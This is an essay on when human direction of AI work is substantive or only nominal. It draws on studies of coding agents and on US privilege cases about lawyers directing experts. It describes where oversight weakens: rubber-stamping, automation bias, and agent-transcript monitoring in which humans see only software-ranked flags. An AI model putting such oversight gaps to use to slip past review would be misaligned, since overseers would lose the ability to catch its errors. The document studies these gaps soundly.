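# When human direction of AI work is real and when it is only a formality

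## What is the difference between directing AI work and signing it off?

A person directs AI work by helping to decide what an AI system produces and by finding its mistakes. Courts, regulators and employers increasingly have to judge how much of this a person did, because people now put their names to letters, code, legal research and scientific papers that an AI system wrote. A signature shows that someone accepted responsibility for the work, but it is weak evidence that they influenced it, because signing takes the same effort whether or not anyone has read the work.

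Suppose two managers, Paul and Ruth, each have to send 300 job applicants a rejection letter drafted by an AI system. Paul approves his batch in four hours, or 48 seconds per letter. Ruth sets the criteria for rejection before the system starts, reads the applicants' files, compares them with the drafts and changes twelve of the drafts. Both managers sign every letter, and an applicant could not tell from the letter which kind of manager had signed it.

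Most adults read around 240 words a minute, so in forty-eight seconds Paul could have read a 190-word letter from start to finish, and he would probably have noticed a garbled or insulting sentence. But he had no time to open the application and check the letter's stated reason for rejection, that the applicant lacked the licence.

Ruth's direction was substantive: her judgement made a difference to the output. Paul's was nominal, meaning that it existed in his job title and his signature but made no difference to what the applicants received. (Contracts can create nominal direction too, for instance when a consultant's terms name a supervisor who never looks at the work.)

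### Shaping and checking

Substantive direction can consist of shaping, checking, or both. Shaping means making the choices that determine what the output contains or does. Ruth shaped the letters when she set the criteria. Checking means examining the output in a way that would probably reveal an error, as Ruth did when she compared the drafts with the files. Much reading does not count as checking by this definition. Paul may have read every word he signed, but reading alone probably would not have revealed a false reason for rejection, since it reads as smoothly as a true one.

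A person can shape AI work without checking the results, or only check them. Suppose Ruth had spent a week on the criteria and then sent the letters unread. Her choices would have influenced every letter, but if the system had misread forty applications, forty people would have received a wrong answer under her name. If head office had instead set the criteria and Ruth had only compared the letters with the files, she would have had no say in who deserved rejection, but she would still have protected applicants from the system's mistakes.

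Saying that someone directed AI work, or checked it before signing it off, is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If Ruth shaped the letters, they would have come out differently without her. If she checked them, she would probably have caught an error had there been one. A reviewer can check the letters properly without changing anything. If all 300 drafts are correct, a careful reviewer and a careless one send out identical letters, and they differ only in what they would have done with a wrong draft. The number of corrections is therefore limited evidence of how much a reviewer shaped the letters or how carefully she checked them. Ruth's twelve changes, for example, could all have been to commas.

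"Without her" also needs care, because in one sense anybody who presses a button makes a difference. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an experiment with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little instruction between steps. In five runs, the agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a draft research paper. The human only set the API key (the credential that gives a program access to an AI model) and opened the terminal. A separate management agent sent every message after the start message: 14 to resume work after a stop and 5 to relay a review.

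The papers could not have been produced without that human, but anyone else with a working key would have done just as well, so it is more useful to compare that person with a stand-in who only passes the work along. By that comparison, the person at the terminal shaped nothing. Whoever designed the experiment and wrote the start message did shape the papers from a distance, though it is not obvious how distant that influence can be and still count as direction. Ruth's criteria raise a milder form of the same difficulty. If her only criterion was "reject weak candidates", the system made nearly all the choices that mattered.

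Nobody can rerun the afternoon without Ruth to see how the work would have turned out, so judges, regulators and researchers infer direction from instructions, emails, edits, time records and testimony. Researchers have an advantage because they can plant errors in the material and count how many a reviewer finds. But much of their evidence about everyday work still comes from logs, and it is easy to read too much into those.

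The *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined software changes that developers had assigned to an AI agent, Copilot. For most types of change, those in which a human intervened were more likely to be accepted into the project. The interventions were short, with a median of two rounds between developer and agent. The developers' comments may have improved the code, or developers may comment only on code they already mean to keep, in which case the comments did little to bring about its acceptance.

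*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because its records of real coding sessions cover shaping and checking separately. Users pushed back against the agent after about 46% of prompts. The rate was much the same among users who left all the code-writing to the agent (vibe coding), so they were not simply passive. But an automated scanner found that vibe coding introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, compared with 0.15 when user and agent wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. The projects and users may have differed in other ways, but this is the pattern one would expect if people readily object to problems they can see, such as a missing feature, and seldom examine the code for hidden faults. If so, frequent objections in a session log are decent evidence that the user shaped the work, but poor evidence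 that they checked it.

It is even harder to tell from a job description whether someone's direction of AI work is real. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts users by their role towards an agent, in order of rising agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator or a collaborator shapes the work more or less by definition. Whether an approver does depends on what happens before the approval. The role covers both Paul and an auditor who traces each figure back to its receipt.

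### Terms from psychology and law

Rubber-stamping is approving output without considering whether it is right, whatever the reason. Paul may have trusted the system, been bored, or had a superior who wanted the batch out by five o'clock.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. Experiments on reviewers have found that it can affect people who are trying to do the job properly. Suppose Ruth reads a draft before she reads the file. The draft gives a missing licence as the reason, so she looks for a licence in the file, does not see one on the page where she expects it, and moves on. She has considered whether the letter is right, so she has not rubber-stamped it, but the draft determined where she looked and when she stopped. A rule requiring ten minutes on every letter would prevent Paul's kind of afternoon but might do very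 little about Ruth's mistake.

Attorney-client privilege is the US rule that keeps confidential communications between a lawyer and client out of evidence if they were made for legal advice. If a company emails its lawyer to ask whether it has broken a contract, the other side in a lawsuit generally cannot obtain the email. The other side can still ask what the company did, because the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts.

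Work-product protection is the US rule that shields material prepared because of litigation from the opposing side. It extends beyond messages between lawyer and client to material such as notes on a witness or a consultant's analysis for the trial. It is also easier to overcome than attorney-client privilege, because a judge can order a party to hand over factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and could not get the equivalent without undue hardship.

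These rules matter here because they give people a reason to claim direction that never took place. Since *United States v. Kovel* in 1961, courts have accepted that privilege can cover an outside expert, such as an accountant, engineer or investigator, who helps a lawyer give legal advice. A company with an awkward report therefore wants to show that a lawyer directed the expert who wrote it, while its opponent wants to show that the lawyer only forwarded the invoices. Judges have been deciding between such accounts for more than sixty years, with each side paid to find flaws in the other's. Few other fields seem to have so long a record of testing whether a claimed supervisor really supervised.

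These cases are an imperfect guide to AI work because privilege disputes are about secrecy. A lawyer can direct an expert closely and still get a report full of errors, and those errors don't affect the privilege. The cases are therefore likely to be more useful for understanding shaping than checking.

### How much agents do between instructions

When an AI system produced one paragraph at a time, the person asking for it usually read each one before requesting the next. This meant they did some shaping and checking as they went, even if they hadn't planned to. With agents, much of this incidental shaping and checking no longer happens.

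The most recent figures come from OpenAI and concern its own researchers. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate as well as better agents. Success also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI put the rate without intervention at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

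These hours measure the size of the task, not how long the agent runs, which can be far shorter. According to the summary in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an earlier analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, found that the longest one in a thousand runs of its coding agent had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. Someone can therefore return from a meeting to work that would have taken a colleague half a day, and has to decide how much of it to read.

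Agents also run in parallel. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average at OpenAI of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent activity per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only watching would have about ten minutes for each of those hours. Running time is a crude measure, since an hour of agent activity may produce very little that needs reading, but nobody could follow this much work step by step.

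*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. OpenAI itself was an extreme case, with 28.6% of Codex users there running five or more agents at once at some point in a single week of June 2026. Among people with personal accounts, 63.9% never ran even two at once. But individual users are quickly starting to delegate larger tasks. The share who had delegated at least one task worth more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, based on an AI model's time estimates. The first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to call for over an hour of human work, which suggests that people start with a broad assignment and then adjust the result in smaller steps.

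Those adjustments are a reason not to assume that human direction has become a formality wherever agents do a lot of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had involved at least one human intervention during the previous six months. People also still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, which shaped the work at the level where it probably matters most. But the number of interventions is little evidence of how well anyone checked the results.

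Anthropic's figures leave a similar gap. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which could be supervision like Ruth's or like Paul's. In June, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human code review had become the constraint on the company's work as Claude wrote more of the code.

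Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers oversight of the agents' conduct. Software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for a closer look, and human reviewers see the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. This may be a sensible use of limited attention if the software ranks the transcripts well. But the quality of the oversight then depends mostly on the ranking, and a careful reading of the 50 would not reveal any transcripts that the software had wrongly left among the other 99,950.

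## How do courts tell real attorney direction from paperwork?

US judges mostly decide whether a lawyer really directed an expert's work by looking at who asked for it, what the expert contributed and who used the result. A contract that puts the expert under a lawyer's direction helps a little, but companies with such contracts have still lost. The side that wants to keep a document secret normally has to prove that the protection applies, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

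### The accountant as interpreter

The leading case is *United States v. Kovel* (1961), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Judges still cite it, including in *United States v. Heppner*, a 2026 case about a defendant's use of an AI chatbot.

Kovel, a former agent of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had worked since 1943 for a law firm that specialised in tax. In September 1961 a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges, summoned him to testify in its investigation of Hopps, a client of the firm. Kovel admitted receiving a statement of Hopps's assets and liabilities but refused to say what it was for. The firm had told the prosecutor that Kovel worked under the partners' direct supervision and so could not reveal what the client had told him. The trial judge thought the matter was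 simple because Kovel wasn't a lawyer. When Kovel asked to speak, the judge replied, "I'm not going to listen," and the next day he sentenced Kovel to a year in prison for contempt of court.

On appeal, both sides argued for rules that would make it irrelevant how Kovel and the lawyers had worked together. Kovel argued that privilege automatically covered anything a client told a law firm's employee, while the government argued that it could never cover a conversation with an accountant. Judge Henry Friendly rejected both rules. He reasoned that lawyers can't do their work without help, so privilege has to cover some of their helpers. But he thought a law firm should not be able to extend it to accountants, scientists or investigators who are "operating under their own steam" just by putting them on the payroll.

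To find the line between the two, Friendly imagined a client who speaks only a foreign language, and four ways of getting the client's story to the lawyer:

1. The lawyer sends the client to an interpreter for a literal translation.
2. The lawyer knows a little of the language and has a more fluent employee in the room to help.
3. The client brings along someone who does the same job.
4. The lawyer knows none of the language and sends the client to someone who does. That person interviews the client on the lawyer's behalf and writes a summary, perhaps drawing on their own knowledge.

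The government accepted that privilege covered the first arrangement, and Friendly saw no good reason to treat the other three differently. The fourth leaves the interpreter free to choose the follow-up questions and decide what to leave out, and the lawyer cannot compare the summary with what the client said. Friendly accepted it anyway, because the interview was a step towards the lawyer's advice.

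He went on to say that accounting is a foreign language to almost all lawyers some of the time. A lawyer may therefore tell a client to take the story to an accountant first, "either in the specific case or generally", and need not sit through the conversation. This requires very little direction, and a tax firm could presumably provide it through a standing practice of sending new clients to an accountant first.

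Friendly was much stricter about purpose. The client has to be seeking legal advice from the lawyer. If the client wants only accounting, or wants the accountant's own advice, there is no privilege. He admitted that this line could look arbitrary. A client who talks to an accountant before hiring a lawyer gets no privilege for that conversation, but one who hires the lawyer first may get it for much the same conversation. He also thought the line would be hard to apply, and that judges could hardly leave such cases to computers.

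The test was hard to apply to Kovel. Because each side had argued for an all-or-nothing rule, nobody had shown why Hopps talked to Kovel instead of to Kamerman, the partner who employed Kovel. Perhaps Kamerman had told Hopps to go over the transactions with Kovel first, or Hopps just wanted the opinion of a former tax agent. Kovel's eighteen years on the firm's payroll and the firm's statement that its partners supervised him did not settle the question. The appeals court cancelled the sentence and sent the case back for the trial judge to find out.

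### What people wrote down at the time

Missing evidence also decided the Second Circuit's *United States v. Adlman* (1995). Monroe Adlman was a lawyer and the vice president for taxes at Sequa, an aerospace manufacturer. In 1989 Sequa planned to combine two subsidiaries, which would produce a tax loss of about $290 million. Adlman asked Paul Sheahen, a partner at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, to write a memorandum on the tax consequences. Sheahen sent a draft, revised it to address Adlman's questions, and delivered a final version. When the IRS demanded both versions, Sequa replied that Sheahen had been Adlman's interpreter in the sense of *Kovel*.

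Adlman seems to have shaped the memorandum at least a little, since he set the question and his comments changed the draft. But the trial judge found that the memorandum was not privileged, and the appeals court agreed that the evidence supported him. Andersen was Sequa's regular auditor and was already advising its management on the same deal. Its bills did not separate the memorandum from its other work, and its staff produced every written analysis of the tax consequences. Two days after finishing the memorandum, Sheahen wrote directly to Sequa's head of finance, recommending how to structure the deal and offering to discuss carrying it out. He mentioned in the letter that Adlman had reviewed and approved the tax implications. The judges did not return to this approval when they weighed the evidence, and like Paul's signature on the rejection letters, it showed very little about what Adlman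 had contributed.

On the other side, Sequa had sworn statements from Adlman, Sheahen, the head of finance and the chief executive that Andersen had been helping Adlman give legal advice. Judge Pierre Leval was unimpressed, because people with an interest in the outcome had prepared the statements for the lawsuit four years later, and no document from 1989 backed them up.

Documents from the time are usually better evidence than later accounts because the writers don't yet know which version of events they will need. That advantage was probably smaller here. Adlman swore that he had "no doubt" in 1989 that Sequa would end up in litigation with the IRS, so he already had a motive to write a helpful engagement letter. If he had written one, it might have persuaded the court even though Sheahen's work would have been the same.

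Kim Gruetzmacher's *Privileged Communications with Accountants* (2003), in the Marquette Law Review, argues that if courts insist on proof from the time, those who "paper" the file with the right agreements and bills will win and those who are a bit sloppy will lose, whatever the real relationship was. Leval had anticipated this complaint in a footnote, where he wrote that the law does not require a separate contract or separate bills, and that the judges had only applied common sense to a case in which all the documents weighed against privilege. That is a fair description of what they did. Still, when the same court returned to Sequa's memorandum in 1998, Judge Amalya Kearse wrote in dissent that privilege had failed only because Sequa had made no record distinguishing this consultation from its normal business with Andersen. If she was right, a two-page letter recording that distinction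 might have preserved the privilege.

The First Circuit's *Cavallaro v. United States* (2002) shows what can go wrong when an engagement letter names the wrong client. William and Patricia Cavallaro owned a company that made glue-dispensing machines, and their sons owned the company that sold the machines. In 1994 the sons' company hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young under a letter stating that all its services were solely for the benefit of that company and its shareholders. The parents had their own lawyers, at Hale and Dorr. The family, the accountants and the lawyers met on December 19, 1994, and the parents later claimed that Ernst & Young had been helping Hale and Dorr give legal advice from that day on.

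Four days before the meeting, Ernst & Young had suggested that the parents would own as much as 85% of the shares if the two companies merged. A year later, after the firm had produced a new valuation, the parents took 19%. The merged company then sold for about $97 million. The IRS suspected that the parents had disguised a large gift to their sons, and it demanded Ernst & Young's files.

Judge Sandra Lynch and her colleagues ordered the firm to hand over the documents. Nobody had recorded any change in the accountants' role at the time of the meeting. Lynch also thought the order of events mattered. A client who first hires an accountant for accounting and only later brings in a lawyer has to show with particular care that the accountant really became the lawyer's helper. Quoting a treatise, she explained that the lawyer's retention of the accountant may be "simply a subterfuge". She added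 that putting an accountant on a lawyer's payroll would not be enough by itself.

The parents also said that Ernst & Young had reviewed, among other things, whether the facts in the lawyers' analysis matched the accounting records, which means the accountants were checking the lawyers' work. Lynch accepted that this might have improved the legal advice but held that it was not enough. The help had to be "nearly indispensable" or serve some specialised purpose in passing information between client and lawyer. That standard seems stricter than Friendly's "necessary, or at least highly useful", which Lynch also quoted.

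She also doubted that the lawyer had needed an interpreter at all, because he was a senior partner with more than twenty years' experience of estates and the taxes on them. This fits awkwardly with *Adlman*, where the judges counted the lawyer's lack of expertise against him. Adlman admitted that he was no expert on corporate reorganisations, which suggested that the advice was really Andersen's. Together, the rulings favour a lawyer who knows enough to form a judgement but needs help to understand the client's facts. That may be the right line, but it excludes lawyers who need an expert most because they know too little to form a judgement themselves.

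### When the expert knows something the client doesn't

Unlike an interpreter, who passes on what the client already knows, the expert in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Ackert* (1999) provided new information. David Ackert, an investment banker at Goldman Sachs, had proposed a deal that would reduce the film company Paramount's taxes. Paramount's tax lawyer, Eugene Meyers, met him several more times to learn how the deal would work. When the IRS wanted to question Ackert seven years later, Paramount argued that Meyers could not have advised it without those conversations.

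Leval, writing again, was willing to assume that this was true, and even that the conversations had helped the legal advice significantly. But privilege exists so that clients will speak openly to their lawyers, and Meyers wanted information from Ackert that Paramount did not have, rather than an explanation of something Paramount had told him. The court therefore allowed the IRS to question Ackert, but left open whether a particular question might touch on something privileged.

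In this case Meyers directed the exchange. He started the conversations, decided what to ask, and used the answers in his own analysis. The court still ruled against privilege, because Ackert was contributing facts and ideas of his own. A ruling against privilege therefore doesn't always mean that the lawyer's direction was nominal. Anyone using these cases as a guide to human direction of AI work has to separate rulings based on whether the lawyer made a difference from those based on the purpose of privilege.

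It can also be hard to say where translation stops. Friendly's fourth interpreter was allowed to draw on personal knowledge when summarising the client's story. If an accountant reads a client's ledgers and concludes that the client owes a million dollars in tax, the accountant has interpreted the client's information but has surely also told the client something new.

### Would the document have existed anyway?

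Sequa lost on attorney-client privilege in 1995, but it could still claim work-product protection, a separate rule for material prepared in anticipation of litigation. The Second Circuit set out how to test such a claim in *United States v. Adlman* (1998). Some courts protected a document only if its main purpose was to help in a lawsuit. Sequa would probably have lost under that standard, since it wanted the memorandum to help it decide whether to go ahead with the deal. Leval and a colleague, with Kearse dissenting, instead asked whether the document was prepared because of the expected litigation. If so, it could qualify even if the company also used it to make a business decision.

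However, a document does not qualify if the company would have produced it in "substantially similar form" without any prospect of litigation. This condition has mattered more in later cases than the rest of the ruling. The judges thought Sequa clearly had a lawsuit in mind when it ordered the memorandum, but they could not tell whether a company planning a deal of this size would have ordered much the same analysis anyway. They sent the case back for the trial judge to decide.

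Under the work-product test, courts consider whether a document would have been prepared without the lawsuit. A test of direction would similarly consider what would have happened if the lawyer had been replaced by a stand-in who only passed the work along. The two tests can give different results. A company can prepare protected work product without a lawyer, and it may have to give the other side a report that a lawyer directed throughout because the business needed that report anyway.

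Whether a report was prepared because of a lawsuit and whether lawyers shaped it are often linked in practice. Companies usually bring in outside lawyers after an accident or a data breach because they expect lawsuits, so without the lawsuit there would be no lawyer. If the expert's report would have been much the same anyway, the lawyer can't have shaped it much. A company's loss on this point is therefore some evidence that its lawyers' direction was nominal. The evidence is limited, though, because the judge usually finds only that the company failed to prove the report would have been different. Nor does a win show that the lawyers shaped anything, since an expert might write a report purely for a lawsuit and receive no instruction beyond "please investigate".

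### The law firm that papered the arrangement

The most useful recent cases come from data breaches, because a company that suffers one has reason to investigate both to repair its systems and to defend itself in court. In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the company was a law firm. Hackers broke into Clark Hill's network in September 2017, and confidential information about a former client, Guo Wengui, became public. Guo sued and asked for every report on the firm's investigation.

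Clark Hill's position was strong on paper. Its outside lawyers, Musick, Peeler & Garrett, had hired the security consultants Duff & Phelps, and under the engagement letter the consultants' "sole purpose" was to help those lawyers gather information for timely legal advice. Clark Hill argued that there had been two separate investigations, one by its usual security company, eSentire, which also repaired the damage so that business could continue, and one by Duff & Phelps for the lawyers. It had handed over the documents from eSentire's work but argued that those from Duff & Phelps's work were secret.

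Judge James Boasberg compared this account with the records and found little support for the first investigation. On September 13, the day after the attack began, eSentire sent a timeline that it said might not be complete. Clark Hill could produce nothing to show that eSentire did any investigating or repair work after September 14, although the attack may still have been going on. At 1:30 p.m. on September 14, by his own account, Clark Hill's director of information security, Eric Rouseau, spoke to Duff & Phelps "to request help with incident". The consultants arrived at 11:45 that night and started work. In internal emails about a call the next morning, people at Clark Hill called them "the incident response team". The engagement letters were also dated September 14, so they were not added later, but the consultants came to do the same work that eSentire had just stopped doing.

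The firm had also damaged its own argument. Guo had asked in writing how and why the attack happened, and Clark Hill replied that its understanding was privileged because it was "based solely on the advice of outside counsel and consultants" whom those lawyers had retained. If that was true, eSentire's supposed investigation had taught the firm nothing about the attack. Rouseau swore that "because of eSentire's work" the firm had not needed the Duff & Phelps report to keep the business running, but Boasberg pointed out that this was not the same as swearing that eSentire had carried out its own investigation.

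Clark Hill's use of the report weakened its case further. The firm gave it to members of its leadership and its IT team and to the FBI. Its general counsel said that the firm had used the report to help manage "any issues", including possible litigation, which implied that litigation was not the only issue. Boasberg thought the firm had probably shared the report so widely because no other document set out the facts. He read it in private and found pages of specific advice on how Clark Hill should tighten its security.

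Boasberg rejected both claims to secrecy. The work-product claim failed because a law firm with sensitive files needs to know how a breach happened whether or not anyone sues, so Clark Hill would probably have commissioned much the same report anyway. The attorney-client privilege claim failed because the firm really wanted Duff & Phelps's security expertise. Friendly had excluded that situation from the privilege when he distinguished the accountant's advice from the lawyer's. Boasberg wrote that Clark Hill had "papered the arrangement using its attorneys", which was not enough in itself.

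This partly answers Gruetzmacher. Clark Hill had the right agreements, signed on the right day, but its claim failed because other records contradicted it. Guo could point to those records because Clark Hill's staff had written candid emails and time notes during an emergency. If the staff had been more careful, the paperwork might have been much more convincing.

The ruling also leaves open how closely the outside lawyers supervised the consultants. Boasberg described no instruction from the lawyers that changed the course of the investigation, which would fit with their having done little beyond being named on the contract. He did not need to decide that, because the firm would have needed to find out how the hackers got in even if the lawyers had planned every interview.

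### Target and Experian kept theirs

Clark Hill had modelled its argument on *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach* (2015), in which a Minnesota judge largely upheld the retailer Target's privilege claims after a 2013 breach. According to the law firm Hunton, the customers and banks on the other side argued that Target would have had to investigate and fix the breach regardless of any lawsuit, to keep its customers and protect itself from further attacks. This was a good argument, but Target replied that it had done that work in an investigation it did not claim was privileged, and that the disputed material came from a second one.

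Both investigations used people from Verizon. One team examined the breach for the credit card brands. The other worked for Target's lawyers, educating them about the breach so that they could advise the company and defend it in court. According to a sworn declaration, the two teams did not communicate about the substance of the lawyers' investigation. The judge also read disputed documents in private before ruling.

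Boasberg listed three differences between the cases. Target really had run an ordinary investigation alongside the lawyers' one. There was no sign that it had shared the lawyers' report as widely for other purposes. And the report did not focus on repairing the breach. (He was careful to add "even assuming it is correct" about the Target decision, which did not bind him.)

The first difference is the most informative, because if a company already has one team's full account of what happened, it is much harder to explain a second team's report except by the lawyers' needs. But a separate team is evidence of why the work was done, and only weak evidence of whether the lawyers shaped it. They might have set detailed questions for their Verizon team or just waited for its report.

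The other success was *In re Experian Data Breach Litigation* (2017), about a report that the security company Mandiant wrote after a breach at the credit-reporting company Experian. The judge relied heavily on the fact that Experian had kept the full version from its own incident response team. He reasoned that the team would have received the report if it had been more relevant to repairing the systems than to the lawsuit. The judge also accepted that Mandiant's earlier work for Experian was separate, without comparing the two jobs in detail.

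Withholding a report from people who could use it is good evidence that the report was meant for the company's lawyers, because a company that only pretends to need it for them will usually want its engineers to have it too. Experian showed that its report was for its lawyers partly in this way. But treating withholding as evidence also rewards a company for keeping information about a security hole from the staff who have to close it.

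### Capital One had already ordered the report

The judges in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020) could compare the lawyers' arrangement with Mandiant to an earlier one, because the bank had hired the same consultants before the breach came to light. Capital One had held a general contract with Mandiant since November 2015. Under a further agreement in January 2019, Mandiant promised to respond to security incidents, analyse what had happened, help with repairs and deliver a final report. Capital One paid a retainer for this work and booked it as a "business critical" expense instead of a legal one. According to the National Law Review, the retainer covered 285 hours of Mandiant's time.

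Capital One confirmed a breach in July 2019 and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on July 20. Four days later, the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a new letter saying that Mandiant would work "as directed by counsel" and deliver its report to Debevoise. The listed services and payment terms were the same as before. Two days later, an addendum added penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

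In May 2020, Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered Capital One to hand over the report. The law firm Willkie (2020) lists four facts he weighed against the bank: its long relationship with Mandiant, the identical services in the two agreements, the "business critical" label on the retainer, and the wide distribution of the report. The bank objected, and in June District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order.

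Capital One argued that without Debevoise, Mandiant would have concentrated on repairs, and the investigation and report would have been very different. If the bank had proved that its lawyers shaped the work in this way, it might well have won. But Trenga compared the two agreements and found the claim hollow. The second agreement differed mainly in that it mentioned this particular breach and gave Debevoise a role. He agreed with Anderson that the only significant evidence about the work itself was that it took place at the direction of outside lawyers and that the report went to them first. Emails in which Debevoise told Mandiant to pursue one question and drop another would presumably have been more useful, as would early drafts with the lawyers' changes.

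In an earlier case about the health insurer Premera, Mandiant was already reviewing the company's systems when it discovered a breach. The judge wrote that the only thing that seemed to change for Mandiant after lawyers became involved was "the identity of its direct supervisor".

The payments supported the same conclusion. Mandiant first used up the retainer, and then Capital One paid it from the cybersecurity department's budget. Mandiant delivered its report on September 4, and the bank later relabeled the payments as legal expenses, in December 2019 according to an analysis on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. The original label is informative because it shows that the bank treated the work as a security expense while it was being done. Budget labels are otherwise a poor guide to who directed the work, since they are easy to change.

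Debevoise received the report first, then sent it, or had it sent, to the bank's legal department, its board of directors, about 50 employees, a general mailbox in the corporate governance office, four regulators and the bank's accountant. Capital One complained that the magistrate had punished it for sharing a protected document. Trenga replied that the distribution was evidence of why the bank had wanted the report and had not removed any protection. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a bank might order a report purely for its lawyers and only later discover that its regulators needed to see it.

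Capital One had something like Target's second investigation, a short internal report by its own cybersecurity staff. Trenga was not persuaded, because nothing suggested that it resembled what Mandiant would have written for the bank without Debevoise. The report therefore did not show that the bank's ordinary needs had been met.

The bank's last argument was that if companies lost protection because they already had a security firm on retainer, they would either stop keeping one or hire an unfamiliar one in the middle of a crisis. Trenga answered that companies could use different security firms, different descriptions of the work or different teams. He also quoted an insurance executive's view that his fellow judge's order gave companies a "road map" for keeping such reports privileged. In *Is Your Privilege On Target?*, Kohne, Pierce and Turetsky (2015) had similarly called the reasoning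 in the Target decision instructive for companies writing their own procedures.

Companies can learn from each published ruling which facts judges look for. A company can use that knowledge honestly, by having its lawyers ask for a different investigation, or it can change only the description of the work. Each ruling therefore makes the next judge's job a little harder, because the judge has to tell these two responses apart.

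### How a party could stage the evidence

Some of these facts are much harder to stage than others. A lawyer can produce an engagement letter in ten minutes, but a genuine second investigation may cost as much as the first, and keeping a report from the engineers means they have to work without it. The facts that are harder to stage are generally better evidence, although nearly all of them can be imitated with less effort. The table lists the facts the judges relied on. Its last column is an inference about what a determined party could do, not a list of what these companies did.

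| Fact | Where it mattered | What it suggests | How a party could stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the client came to talk to the expert | *Kovel* | Whether the client wanted the lawyer's advice or the expert's | The lawyer sends every client a standard email telling them to speak to the expert first |
| A contract puts the expert under the lawyer's direction | *Clark Hill*, *Capital One* | Very little without other evidence | The lawyer signs a template on the day the work starts |
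| Records from the time describe a distinct role for the expert | *Adlman* (1995), *Cavallaro* | The parties understood the role that way before the dispute | Someone who expects a dispute writes a helpful memo at the outset |
| The expert already did similar work for the client | *Adlman* (1995), *Cavallaro*, *Capital One* | The lawyer may have joined an existing business arrangement | The lawyer hires a new firm and gives it the same task |
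| The description of the work stays the same after the lawyer arrives | *Capital One* | The lawyer probably changed little | The lawyer rewrites the description and leaves the work alone |
| Separate bills and a legal budget | *Adlman* (1995), *Capital One* | How the client regarded the work when paying for it | The client books the expert as a legal expense from the first day |
| The expert writes all the analysis and advises management directly | *Adlman* (1995) | The advice is the expert's | The lawyer forwards the analysis under a short covering note |
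| The expert supplies information the client lacked | *Ackert* | The expert is a source, not an interpreter | The parties describe the expert's own findings as an explanation of the client's data |
| A separate investigation serves the business | *Target*, *Clark Hill* | The lawyers' investigation had its own purpose | The company orders a thin business report and saves the real findings for the lawyers |
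| The report contains advice on repairs | *Clark Hill* | The business needed the report anyway | The expert gives the repair advice by telephone |
| Many people outside the legal team receive the report | *Clark Hill*, *Capital One* | The report had uses besides legal advice | The lawyers keep the written report and brief everyone else aloud |

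## What have courts decided about AI work and attorney direction?

Courts have so far ruled mostly on AI work that no lawyer directed. No court appears to have decided whether attorney-client privilege covers a client's use of an AI system at a lawyer's instruction. In the best-known case, the lawyers admitted they had given no such instruction, so the judge did not have to decide whether their direction was real.

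### Heppner's 31 documents

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan had to decide whether prosecutors could read a defendant's exchanges with Claude. A grand jury had charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding a company's investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents arrested him in early November 2025, searched his home, and took documents and devices. His lawyers told the prosecutors that this material included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

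Heppner had created the documents after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. His lawyers described them as reports outlining a defence strategy and possible arguments about the facts and the law. Some of what he typed into Claude had come from his lawyers. He meant to discuss the results with his lawyers, and he later shared the results with them. But the lawyers conceded that they "did not direct [Heppner] to run Claude searches".

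Rakoff found that the documents lacked at least two, and perhaps all three, of the elements of attorney-client privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and his lawyer. They were not confidential either, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators.

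The third element, that the client was seeking legal advice, was a closer call. Heppner said he had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyers. But because he had done so on his own initiative, Rakoff thought the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Sharing the documents with the lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

The claim to work-product protection also failed. Rakoff read his circuit's rule as protecting material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel", and Heppner's lawyers agreed that he had acted of his own volition. They also conceded that, although the documents had affected their strategy, they did not "reflect" it when he created them.

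The difference between "reflect" and "affect" is roughly whether the lawyer shaped the document. A document reflects a lawyer's strategy if the lawyer's thinking influenced it, but it can affect the strategy without any influence from the lawyer. If a client brings in an excellent idea from a chatbot and the lawyer builds the whole defence on it, the lawyer still didn't direct the chatbot.

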